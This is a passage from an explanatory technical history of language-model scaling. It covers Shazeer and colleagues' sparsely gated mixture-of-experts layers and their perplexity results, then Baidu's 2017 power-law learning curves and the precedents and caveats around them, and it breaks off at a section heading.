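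In *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning*, Cho and Bengio (2014) compared neural networks with decision trees. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million endpoints, each with its own parameters, but reaching one takes only 20 steps. A neural network performs about one multiplication per parameter. Cho and Bengio proposed using the on-off pattern of a few units to select one of many weight matrices, but they ran no experiments. They thought a proper test would need speech or language data with around a billion examples.

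The mixture of experts dates from 1991. It consists of several networks, the experts, and a gating network that weights their outputs differently for each input. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, put two such layers into one network and trained it to recognise handwritten digits that they had shifted around the image. The first layer's experts came to specialise by the digit's position, and the second layer's by which digit it was. But the network still ran every expert on every image, so it saved no computation. Eigen and his colleagues described running only the top few experts as the necessary next step.

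That step makes training harder. Training nudges parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, but the choice to run or skip an expert can't be nudged. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues got around this in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) by using reinforcement learning, which tries different choices and makes the successful ones more likely. Shazeer and colleagues judged that nobody had yet got a massive improvement from conditional computation. They blamed this partly on the data, because earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, hardly enough to train millions of parameters, let alone billions.

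### How the layer works

Their language models have a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. For each word, the layer receives a vector x from the first LSTM and passes on a weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i, n is the number of experts and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the gating network gives expert i. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and the model doesn't compute the outputs of experts with zero weight.

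In the main experiments, each expert is a small feed-forward network that expands 512 numbers to 1,024 and compresses them back to 512, which takes about a million parameters. Four experts run for each word and together use about 4 million multiplications, while each of the two LSTM layers uses about 2 million. The LSTM layers, with 512 cells each, hold all memory of the sentence, so adding experts does not enlarge the recurrent state.

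The gating network first computes a score for every expert and adds random noise to it:

$$H(x)_i=(x\cdot W_g)_i+\varepsilon_i\,\sigma_i(x),\qquad \sigma_i(x)=\ln\!\left(1+e^{(x\cdot W_{\text{noise}})_i}\right)$$

$W_g$ and $W_{\text{noise}}$ are tables of parameters, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The formula for $\sigma_i$ keeps the size of the noise positive. The gating network then keeps the k highest scores, replaces the others with minus infinity and applies a softmax, which turns minus infinity into a weight of zero:

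$$G(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{KeepTopK}(H(x),k)\big)$$

Suppose there are four experts and k is 2. For some word, the scores before noise are 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, and the noise adds 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. The noisy scores are then 1.5, 1.9, 0.7 and 1.0. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, and the softmax of 1.5 and 1.9 gives them weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The layer's output is $0.40\,E_1(x)+0.60\,E_2(x)$, and experts 3 and 4 do not run. Without the noise, expert 4 would have run instead of expert 1.

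Training the gating network doesn't require reinforcement learning, because the weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly with their scores. If a little more weight on expert 2 would have lowered the loss, training raises expert 2's score for similar inputs. This method needs at least two active experts, because the softmax would give a single active expert a weight of 1 whatever its score, and the prediction loss could not train the gating network. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers later found ways to train models with a single active expert.

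Scoring every expert also takes computation. With 131,072 experts, the gating network's two tables would need 134 million multiplications per word, many times more than the rest of the model outside the softmax. Shazeer and colleagues therefore used two levels of gating for large numbers of experts. The first level selects 2 of 256 groups, and the second selects 2 of the 512 experts in each selected group, which together take only about 1.3 million multiplications per word.

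The trained experts specialised. In a translation model with 2,048 experts, one was most active on the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central role", and another on words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly".

### Keeping all the experts in use

Without a countermeasure, training leads the model to use the same few experts for nearly every input. Eigen and colleagues had seen this in their digit recogniser and explained that the experts that do best on the first few examples get larger weights, learn faster as a result, and so get still larger weights. They set a hard limit on how far an expert's total weight could exceed the average, and temporarily switched off any expert that passed it.

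Shazeer and colleagues instead added two penalties to the training loss. The first penalises unequal importance, where an expert's importance is the sum of its weights over a batch, the set of examples that the network processes in one training step:

$$L_{\text{importance}}=w_{\text{importance}}\cdot \mathrm{CV}\!\left(\sum_{x}G(x)\right)^{2}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. With four experts and a batch of 40 words, the weights add up to 40. If each expert has an importance of 10, the CV is zero and there is no penalty. If two experts have an importance of 20 each and the other two have zero, the squared CV is 1.

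Equal importance can still hide very unequal work. One expert might get a weight of 0.9 on ten words, and another a weight of 0.1 on ninety. The second would then need nine times as much memory and time on its GPU. The other penalty is therefore meant to equalise the number of words per expert. Training cannot use that number directly because it jumps in whole steps, but the noise in the gating network offers a smooth substitute. For each word, one can calculate the probability that expert i would make the top k if its own noise were drawn again:

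$$P(x,i)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(x\cdot W_g)_i-t_i}{\sigma_i(x)}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t_i$ is the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts. In the example with four experts, expert 4 has a score of 1.2 before noise and needs a noisy score above 1.5 to be chosen. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of that is Φ(−0.6), or 0.27. Expert 4 did not run on this word, but the word still adds 0.27 to its load. The penalty is again the squared CV, now of the loads, multiplied by an adjustable strength.

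Shazeer and colleagues tested the penalties on a model with 256 experts, using the One Billion Word Benchmark. Perplexity was 39.8 with neither penalty, 35.6 with only the importance penalty, 35.7 with only the load penalty, and between 35.6 and 35.7 with both, at strengths from 0.01 to 1.0. Either penalty alone was enough for good predictions, and the exact strength hardly mattered. The load penalty mainly helps the hardware by spreading the work more evenly. The busiest expert handled 1.47 times the average number of words with only the importance penalty, and 1.15 times with only the load penalty.

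Without a penalty for uneven use, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load. Since 4 of 256 experts run for each word, the average expert processes one word in 64, so this expert processed more than a quarter of all words. The load was roughly as concentrated as if it had been shared equally among $n/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$ experts, which is about 25 for the reported CV of 3.01. That estimate fits the model's perplexity of 39.8, since a balanced model with 32 experts scored 39.7. Most of the unbalanced model's 273 million parameters outside the word tables seem to have contributed almost nothing, so a parameter count measures capacity only if training uses the parameters.

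### Thousands of experts on a few GPUs

GPUs are efficient when they load a set of weights once and apply them to many examples. Splitting a batch among experts reduces this efficiency because each expert processes fewer examples. If k of n experts run for each example, a batch of b examples leaves each expert with only about kb/n of them. Shazeer and colleagues called this the shrinking batch problem.

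Their main solution was to pool the batches of all GPUs. Every GPU has its own copy of the LSTM layers and processes its own text, but there is only one copy of each expert, on one of the GPUs. Each GPU sends the vectors for its words to wherever the chosen experts are. With d GPUs, an expert gets about

$$\frac{kbd}{n}$$

examples at each step. In the billion-word experiments, 16 GPUs processed about 300,000 words per step, or nearly 19,000 each. With 4 of 4,096 experts active, one GPU's text would give each expert 18 words, while the pooled text gives it almost 300.

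Batches this large are possible because the experts carry nothing over from one word to the next, so they can process all the words in the text at once after the first LSTM layer has gone through it. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that putting experts inside the LSTM would make the models even more powerful, but the experts would then have to process the words one at a time. The design that made huge parameter counts practical therefore kept the new parameters out of the recurrent layers.

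Sending vectors between GPUs is slow compared with arithmetic, so an expert has to do a lot of computation on each vector it receives. The number of multiplications per value sent or received equals the size of the expert's hidden layer, which is 1,024 in the main experiments and up to 8,192 in others.

### Up to 4 billion parameters on one billion words

Shazeer and colleagues first varied the number of experts on the One Billion Word Benchmark. They trained all models for ten passes over the training data, and each model performed between 8.4 and 8.9 million multiplications per word outside the softmax.

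| Experts | Parameters outside the word tables (millions) | Perplexity | Fall in loss per doubling of experts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 45.0 | |
| 32 | 38 | 39.7 | 0.042 |
| 256 | 273 | 35.7 | 0.035 |
| 256, two-level gating | 273 | 36.0 | |
| 1,024, two-level gating | 1,079 | 34.6 | 0.020 |
| 4,096, two-level gating | 4,303 | 34.1 | 0.007 |

The model with four experts runs all of them on every word, so it is a dense network. Its perplexity of 45.0 was about the same as those of the other dense networks that used similar amounts of computation, which ranged from 44.7 to 46.1. The mixture-of-experts layer itself therefore gave no advantage, and the improvement to 34.1 must come from the additional experts. They lowered the loss by 0.28 nats with 6% more arithmetic. When Google made its LSTM four times wider in 2016, the loss fell by 0.21 nats with four times the arithmetic.

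This series is also less open to the tuning objection than Google's widening series, because Shazeer and colleagues searched for the best dropout rate for each model separately. The best rate was 10% for the models with up to 256 experts and 20% for the two largest.

The amount of computation and the size of the recurrent state stayed practically the same, so neither can explain the gain. The model with 4,096 experts had 1,024 memory cells in total and scored 34.1. Google's largest LSTM had 16,384 cells and scored slightly worse, 34.7, after ten passes. A large state was evidently not necessary for a score at this level, perhaps because the benchmark's short, shuffled sentences gave it little to store.

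Comparing the models after ten passes through the training data favors the mixture of experts, though. Google's LSTM reached a perplexity of 30.6 after much longer training, and Shazeer and colleagues stopped all their models at ten passes to save time. The mixture-of-experts model needed 6% of the LSTM's multiplications per word but about 13% of its GPU time (15 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 59 hours on 32), because its GPUs ran less efficiently and the count of multiplications leaves out the softmax.

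Beyond about a billion parameters, more experts helped very little. The last fourfold increase lowered the loss by only 0.015 nats.

More computation still helped at that point. Shazeer and colleagues trained two further models with about the same capacity, 4.3 to 4.4 billion parameters outside the word tables, but with larger LSTM layers and fewer, larger experts. Perplexity fell from 34.1 at 8.9 million multiplications per word to 31.3 at 34 million and 28.0 at 143 million. These two roughly fourfold increases in computation lowered the loss by 0.09 and 0.11 nats, several times as much as the last fourfold increase in capacity. But this is a less clean test than the series with different numbers of experts, because the word vectors also doubled in length and the LSTM layers grew from 512 cells to 1,024 and then 4,096. Part of the gain may come from the larger state.

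The model that scored 28.0 also gives the fairest comparison with Google's largest LSTM. Both performed roughly 150 million multiplications per word and trained on 32 GPUs of the same type. After ten passes through the training data, the mixture-of-experts model was 0.21 nats better and had taken 47 hours, compared with 59 for the LSTM. It also beat the LSTM's final score of 30.6.

### Up to 137 billion parameters on 100 billion words

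Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the gains had run out because there was too little training text. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since with 4 of 4,096 experts active, each expert sees only about 800,000 words of the benchmark's training text, fewer than it has parameters.

They built a similar dataset of about 100 billion words, using shuffled sentences from Google's internal news collection, and trained each model for one pass through it. The models again used about 8 to 10 million multiplications per word. The baseline was a dense network with four LSTM layers of 512 cells.

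| Experts | Parameters outside the word tables (billions) | Perplexity after 10 billion words | Perplexity after 100 billion words | Fall in loss from the row above, after 100 billion words (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline LSTM) | 0.008 | 54.5 | 47.0 | |
| 32 | 0.04 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 0.151 |
| 256 | 0.27 | 42.8 | 35.3 | 0.135 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 0.077 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 30.9 | 0.057 |
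| 16,384 | 17.2 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 0.040 |
| 65,536 | 68.8 | 38.2 | 28.9 | 0.027 |
| 131,072 | 137.6 | 39.8 | 29.2 | −0.010 |

These perplexities are not comparable with those on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The word tables in these models have about 0.1 billion parameters, an eighth as many as in the benchmark models of the same width, which implies a much smaller vocabulary.

From the baseline to 65,536 experts, perplexity fell by 39%, a drop in loss of 0.49 nats, while the number of parameters outside the word tables grew about 8,000-fold. From 256 to 65,536 experts, each fourfold increase lowered the loss by about 70% as much as the previous one. If that pattern continued indefinitely, perplexity would level off at about 27. Four steps are not much to extrapolate from, but they suggest that adding capacity alone, with this much computation and text, would have lowered perplexity only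 a little further.

Extra capacity helped more when the models were trained on more text. Going from 10 to 100 billion words lowered the baseline's loss by 0.15 nats and that of the model with 65,536 experts by 0.28. Some of this could be due to longer training, since the scores after 10 billion words seem to come from the same runs at an earlier point. On the benchmark, where ten passes over 0.8 billion words come to about 8 billion, going from 256 to 4,096 experts lowered the loss by 0.05 nats. On the larger dataset, the same increase lowered the loss by 0.10 nats after 10 billion words, all of them new, and by 0.13 after 100 billion. The datasets and training setups differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but fresh text does seem to matter, not just more training.

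The largest model, with 131,072 experts, did slightly worse than the one with half as many. Shazeer and colleagues suggested that it might be too sparse, meaning that too small a fraction of it was active at a time. Bengio had warned in 2013 that conditional computation would use some parameters so rarely that they would need more data. Each expert in the largest model was trained on about 3 million words in total, or three for each of its parameters. If lack of text was the problem, the largest model should have done relatively worse with less text, and it did. Doubling the number of experts from 65,536 raised the loss by 0.041 nats after 10 billion words of training, compared with 0.010 after 100 billion. So the reversal was probably not caused by a fixed limit on the number of experts. The 0.010-nat difference may also be partly chance, since each model was trained only once.

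The count-based baseline, a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model, scored 45.3 on this dataset, better than the baseline LSTM's 47.0. It had a small advantage because it used all 130 billion words of the collection. With a tenth of that text it had scored 67.1, far behind the LSTM's 54.5 at a similar point. Williams and colleagues had concluded in 2015 that recurrent networks beat 5-grams at any amount of training data, but this result is a counterexample when the recurrent network stays small. The LSTM had about 8 million parameters outside its word tables to learn from 100 billion words, while the 5-gram model had 76 billion parameters and stored more counts as the text grew. With 32 experts added, the neural model scored 40.4, better than the 5-gram model.

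"The same computing cost" here means the same amount of arithmetic; the largest models still needed more hardware. Shazeer and colleagues trained the models with up to 16,384 experts on 32 GPUs, but the two largest needed 64 and 128 to have enough memory. To fit a billion parameters on each GPU, they recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. They also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, which normally triples the memory needed by storing two running averages for every parameter. They dropped one of these averages and kept only row and column averages of the other, so a table of 512 by 1,024 parameters needed 1,536 extra numbers instead of about a million.

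Each GPU performed 1.23 trillion operations per second for the baseline, 0.72 trillion for the model with 65,536 experts, and 0.30 trillion for the largest model. Per word of training, the model with 65,536 experts therefore used at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as the baseline, and the largest model at least 4 times as much. Shazeer and colleagues attributed the largest model's low speed to keeping the batch size the same for all models, even when they added GPUs.

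### Sparse and dense parameters

The 137-billion-parameter model used fewer than 10 million parameters for each word, not counting the word tables, so its size isn't directly comparable to that of a dense network. A dense recurrent network with 137 billion parameters would have needed about 14,000 times as much arithmetic per word, and nobody could have trained one in 2017.

The billion-word results allow a rough comparison at a much smaller size. Interpolation between the models with 32 and 256 experts suggests that a sparse model with 151 million parameters, as many as Google's largest LSTM, would have reached a perplexity of about 37 after ten passes. This would have been 0.06 nats worse than the LSTM, with about an eighteenth of the arithmetic. At this size, a sparse parameter seems to have improved predictions somewhat less than a dense one, but required far less arithmetic. The estimate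 favors the sparse model because the LSTM still had a lot to gain from further training.

The experiments show that adding parameters helps even when computation and recurrent state stay the same, which Google's 2016 series could not establish. They can't be used to predict how far dense models would improve, because adding parameters to a dense model also adds computation. Since more computation still lowered the loss considerably at 4 billion parameters, a dense model would probably gain more from each increase in size than the mixture-of-experts models gained from added experts. This is an inference, however, and the largest dense network in these comparisons had only 151 million parameters outside its word tables.

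Clark and colleagues at DeepMind later trained 168 Transformers, varying the number of experts and the size of the underlying dense model separately. They found that adding parameters and adding computation each improve predictions, but that extra experts help less as the dense model grows. The large gains of 2017 may therefore be partly due to the small size of the underlying LSTMs. Even so, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at each of five training budgets. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the loss fell steadily as the total number of parameters grew, and activating more experts per word lowered it further.

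## Predictable improvement: Baidu's power-law learning curves

Google's experiments showed that larger models predicted text better, but they gave no rule for how much the next increase would help. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported one in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and in all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. For recurrent networks that predict words, each doubling of the training text lowered the loss by about 4.4%.

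How useful such a rule is depends on how far the pattern continues, and on what has to grow along with the data.

### Power laws and three different curves

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For error and training data, it has the form

$$L(m)=a\,m^{b}$$

where m is the amount of data, a is a constant and b is the exponent, which is negative if the error falls. Taking logarithms gives $\ln L=\ln a+b\ln m$, a straight line with slope b. If b is −0.5, four times the data halves the error, whether that means going from 1,000 examples to 4,000 or from 1 billion to 4 billion. If b is −0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the data.

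Three easily confused curves describe improvement with size. The first, a learning curve, shows error against the amount of training data. The second shows how large the best model is for each amount of data. The third shows error against model size, as in Google's widening series, where the training text stayed the same. Baidu measured the first two. The curves' exponents mean different things, so a steeper slope on one does not imply faster progress than a shallower slope on another.

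A learning curve also depends on whether the model grows with the data. A network of fixed size improves with more data until it runs out of capacity, and then its error levels off. Hestness and colleagues showed this with two translation networks, which had 17 and 48 million parameters. Their errors closely followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30. When the team chose the best network size for each amount of data, the exponent was −0.128. The steeper exponents describe how quickly each network approached its plateau, while −0.128 describes the error itself. Baidu's main results all use the best model at each data size.

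### Learning curves before Baidu

Banko and Brill (2001), at Microsoft Research, wanted to improve a grammar checker and wondered whether to work on the algorithms or use more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they studied the task of choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label anything. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on increasing amounts of it.

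Banko and Brill found that accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training text and was still rising at a billion words. They called this pattern log-linear and suggested that researchers reconsider how much they spent on algorithms rather than on text.

They gave exact figures for two of the sets. As the data grew from 1 million to 1 billion words, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". Power laws through these end points would have exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09, not far from those Baidu later found for language. Two points cannot establish the shape of a curve, but Hestness and colleagues thought the averaged results also looked like a power law.

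Theorists had derived much steeper curves. In a classification of simple learning machines, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found that the error after t examples should eventually fall in one of four ways:

- as 1/t, if the examples contain no noise and only one setting of the machine's parameters is correct;
- as 1/t², if the examples contain no noise and a whole range of settings is correct;
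- as 1/√t, if the examples are noisy and the machine gives definite answers;
- towards a constant, with a gap that shrinks as 1/t, if the examples are noisy and the machine's answers are random.

Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, derived a similar 1/t law for the logarithmic loss that language models use. The gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to the machine's complexity divided by the number of examples, t.

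In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues illustrated the exponent of −0.5 with coin tosses. If you estimate how often a fair coin lands heads by counting, the estimate is off by an average of 4 percentage points after 100 tosses and 2 after 400. But a language model has to learn far more than one number, and Baidu's networks grew as the data grew. None of the theory that Hestness and colleagues reviewed explained exponents as small as those they measured.

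The closest precedent in scale came from image recognition, five months before Baidu's paper. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted it to tasks such as locating objects in photographs. They concluded that performance grew logarithmically with the amount of data, rising by a constant amount for each tenfold increase.

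Hestness and colleagues found this conclusion curious, but the two descriptions hardly differ over such a range. When $b\ln m$ is small,

$$m^{b}=e^{b\ln m}\approx 1+b\ln m$$

so a shallow power law looks like a logarithm. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the score for locating objects was 31.9 out of 100 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. A logarithmic curve through these points gives 34.46 at 100 million images. If the shortfall from 100 follows a power law instead, the score at 100 million is 34.51. The difference is far too small to settle the question. The two curves separate only over much longer ranges, where the logarithmic one would eventually exceed 100.

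Sun and colleagues also warned that they had probably underestimated the benefit of data. One training run took two months on 50 GPUs, so they could not search for good settings and relied on experience with datasets of a million images. Their deeper networks also gained more from the extra images. Training on 300 million images instead of a standard dataset of about a million raised the score for locating objects by about 3 points with 152 layers, but by less than 2 with 50. A learning curve can therefore flatten because the model is too small or badly tuned, even if more data could still improve results.

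### Finding the best model for each amount of data

Baidu dealt with both problems by searching for a new model at each data size. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset and took subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before. They scored all the models for a task on the same validation set, which contained none of the training examples.

For the smallest subset, the Baidu researchers tried many combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and units per layer, and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They used its size to guess a range of sizes for the next subset, trained models in that range, kept the best, and so on. In most cases they also varied the learning rate and batch size, and sometimes they repeated training from a different random starting point. Collecting the results for the whole study took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

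This was a much better defence against the tuning objection than Google had in 2016. But Baidu used the same validation set to choose the models and to report their scores, which makes the scores look slightly too good.

The team also removed regularization that might limit a model's capacity, including dropout in the word models. This made it easier to see how large a network each dataset could support, but it also means that "best model size" here is the best size without dropout. Dropout had helped Google's large LSTMs considerably, so the best networks in Baidu's experiments might have been larger with it.

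### Exponents for words, characters and other data

For the word models, Hestness and colleagues used two- or four-layer LSTMs like those of Jozefowicz and colleagues. They trained these models on 0.1% to 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark. To save computation, they kept only the 10,000 most frequent words, so the losses are not comparable with Google's. They also tested recurrent highway networks.

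The loss followed nearly the same power law for all of these networks, with an exponent of −0.0656 that varied by about 1%. The paper's summary table gives −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the highway networks, a larger difference than the text reports. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones at every data size, but they improved at the same rate. The best model size grew more slowly than the data, in proportion to data size raised to the power 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and highway networks, and 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs.

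The character models were highway networks that chose among 98 letters and symbols. The team trained them on between 0.01% and 4% of the benchmark. With ordinary gradient descent, the learning curve's exponent was −0.0936, and the best model size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.78. With Adam, another optimizer, the loss was about 5% lower and the exponent was almost the same, at −0.0954, but the best models were 8 to 11 times larger and their size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.92.

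The table compares the domains. The model-size exponents for translation and speech come from a follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). The last column is calculated from the data exponent, assuming that the power law continues to hold.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent of error against data | Exponent of best model size against data | Data needed to halve the error |
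|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Loss | −0.066 | 0.69 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | −0.094 | 0.78 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Share of wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 0.68 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | −0.30 | 0.54 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Share of wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 0.57 | 9 times |

Language models improved by far the most slowly, but the rows use different measures of error, and the measure affects the exponent. For the same image models, the exponent was −0.309 if only the first guess counted, −0.350 for the loss, and −0.488 if the right answer could be anywhere in the top five guesses. Part of the difference between predicting words and classifying images may therefore come from the measure used. But when both use the loss, the exponent for images is still about five times as large.

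### What the word-model line implies

The 2019 follow-up gives the full equation for the word models. With m in words and the loss in nats,

$$L(m)=13.0\,m^{-0.066}$$

On this line, the loss falls from about 5.3 nats on the smallest subset (about 770,000 words) to about 3.6 on the largest (about 300 million).

Doubling the data reduces loss by 4.4%. Near the top of the measured range, this is a drop of 0.16 nats, which lowers perplexity by about 15%. Google gained as much by adding dropout to its 8,192-cell network.

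The data exponent alone leaves out much of the cost, since the model has to grow too. Let N be the number of parameters in the best model. Combining Baidu's two measured curves gives the loss against model size:

$$L\propto m^{-0.0656},\quad N\propto m^{0.69}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\propto N^{-0.0656/0.69}=N^{-0.095}$$

If compute, C, is proportional to the amount of data times the number of parameters, it grows as the data to the power 1.69. The loss against compute is then

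$$L\propto C^{-0.0656/1.69}=C^{-0.039}$$

The follow-up paper supports the assumption about compute. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos counted the operations in one training step and found that the number grew in proportion to the parameters once models were moderately large. A large word model needed 481 operations per parameter for each training sequence, or about six per parameter for each word if the sequences were 80 words long, as they were in 2017.

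| Training text | Parameters | Compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 4.4% |
| 10 times | 4.9 times | 49 times | 14% |
| 100 times | 24 times | 2,400 times | 26% |
| 39,000 times | 1,500 times | 57 million times | 50% |

These figures are calculations from Baidu's exponents, and the last row is not a forecast. The measurements cover a 400-fold range of data, and halving the loss would take far more than that. Small errors in the exponent also greatly change the result when extrapolating that far. With the −0.070 that the summary table gives for highway networks, halving the loss would take about 20,000 times the data instead of 39,000.

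The implied exponent for model size also assumes that the training text grows with the model. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 6.4% only if the text grows 2.7-fold at the same time. With the same text, doubling a model already at its best size would raise the loss, because the best size in these experiments is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of text.

The compute exponent also does not show the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for each amount of data, regardless of how much compute it required. A smaller model trained on more text might have reached a lower loss with the same compute, but they did not look for one.

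Adding data and parameters may not be enough to sustain Baidu's rate of improvement if the computation per word stays the same. The lowest loss of Google's mixture-of-experts models fell by 7.7% between 10 and 100 billion words of training, whereas Baidu's power law predicts a 14% drop for ten times the data. The comparison is rough, since the datasets differ and the scores at 10 billion words probably come from unfinished runs. But the gap may arise partly because Google's models could grow only by adding experts, which kept the computation per word the same, while Baidu's best models did more arithmetic on every word as they grew.

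### Where the straight line has to end

Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing. Image networks trained on fewer than about 25 examples of each of 1,000 kinds of object had a loss near ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is the loss from giving every kind the same probability. The power-law region begins once there is enough data for the model to learn something useful.

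The curve finally levels off in the irreducible region, where neither more data nor a larger model helps. Part of the irreducible error comes from the task itself. For example, many words could follow "She lives in", and even a perfect model can only give each the right probability. Wrong labels in the data can add to the error. Hestness and colleagues saw the irreducible region in toy problems but in none of their real tasks.

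A model of fixed size can also level off much earlier because its capacity is limited. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. A larger network removed those plateaus, so a plateau in one model's results is not evidence of irreducible error.

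The 2019 paper set a target for word prediction of 2.48 nats per word, close to estimated lower limits for English text. The fitted curve gives a loss of 3.37 nats at the full benchmark's 768 million words. Reaching 2.48 would take about 100 times as much text and a model 23 times as large, with nearly 24 billion parameters. Halving the loss would mean reaching about 1.7 nats, well below the estimated limits. If those limits are right, no amount of text can halve the loss, and the power law must stop holding long before that point.

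It may not apply exactly, though. Baidu's models treated every word outside the 10,000 most frequent as the same "unknown" word, which removes some of the uncertainty in English and should lower the floor. The shape of the curve also points to a lower floor. Suppose that only the part of the loss above a floor E follows a power law:

$$L=E+a\,m^{b},\qquad \text{slope on logarithmic axes}=b\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

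With a floor of 2.48 nats, the slope would have become about 40% shallower between the smallest and largest subsets, but Hestness and colleagues reported a smooth power law over that range. With a floor of 1 nat, the change would have been only 11%, which would be hard to notice. The measurements therefore make a high floor unlikely but cannot rule out a lower one, and the exponent of −0.066 may partly reflect an unmeasured floor.

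### Google's 2016 networks on the same axes

Google's LSTMs can be plotted in a similar way, with loss against the number of parameters outside the word tables. Four of them, with 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 and 151 million such parameters, had perplexities of 54.1, 48.2, 43.7 and 30.6, or losses of 3.99, 3.88, 3.78 and 3.42 nats. On logarithmic axes, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of −0.037 and is within about 0.01 nats of every loss.

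Jozefowicz and colleagues did not fit such a line, and the four networks differ too much for the line to count as a scaling law. The largest had two layers instead of one, a longer projection, a different dropout rate and much more training. A close fit is also not very surprising with only four points and two adjustable parameters.

The slope of −0.037 is much shallower than the −0.095 that Baidu's results imply for model size, but the two don't conflict. Google's networks all trained on the same text, while Baidu's figure assumes that the text grows with the model. Baidu's parameter counts also include the word tables. The slope is close to the −0.039 that Baidu's curves imply for compute, but this may be a coincidence. The computation in Google's LSTM layers grew with their parameters, but the data stayed the same and the training times varied.

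The three smaller networks differ only in width, and a line fitted to them alone has a slope of −0.040. Extended to 151 million LSTM parameters, the size of the largest network and sixteen times that of the largest of the three, the line gives a perplexity of 29.2. Google's two-layer network of that size scored 30.6, only 0.05 nats worse. However, the single-layer network with 8,192 cells and no dropout also had 151 million LSTM parameters, and it scored 37.9, 0.26 nats worse than the line. So someone with only the three small results could have made a good forecast of what Google would achieve at that size, but not of what any particular network of that size would score.

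### How predictable was the improvement?

The loss of Baidu's word models began to drift above the power law when they were trained on about 10% of the benchmark's data, and that of its character models at about 2%. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of a training problem and searched more thoroughly for better settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The retuned word models ended up on the power-law line or just above it.

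They presented this as a practical benefit, because a learning curve can show when a large model is underperforming. This is useful, but it weakens the curve as evidence that the improvement was predictable, because the team searched harder where results were worse than the line than where they already matched it. If the small models had received the same attention, they might have improved too, which would have made the line flatter. The losses of the retuned models are still real results, but it is unclear how much of the line's straightness comes from the data and how much from the uneven tuning.

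A drift above the line could also be the first sign that error is approaching a floor, or that the models are too small. Poor training is the most likely cause, because better tuning closed most of the gap, but the tuned results were "at or just above" the line, so the curve may still bend slightly.

The results also cover a limited range of dataset sizes. No word model trained on more than 40% of the benchmark and no character model on more than 4%, mostly because the largest models ran out of GPU memory. Some training runs had already taken six weeks. The 2019 paper lists 3.37 nats as the current best for word models on the full dataset, but this is exactly what the fitted curve gives for that amount of text. Going from 40% to 100% is a modest extrapolation, over which the loss should fall by about 6%, but a measurement on the full dataset would have tested the prediction.

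Hestness and colleagues argued that faster hardware would bring predictable gains in accuracy, but they inferred this from their curves for data and model size and did not measure how accuracy changed with compute. Their 2019 paper counted the operations in training steps, then projected the requirements of much larger models without training them.

Researchers also could not use the 2017 results to predict how well a particular model would perform. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) made this criticism, noting that earlier studies had shown a power law in data but offered no tools for predicting a specified model's performance. To stay on Baidu's power-law curve, researchers still had to find the right model for each dataset size by trial and error. Baidu could predict roughly how well the best model would perform after a thorough search, but only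 within a limited range.

### Where the exponents might come from

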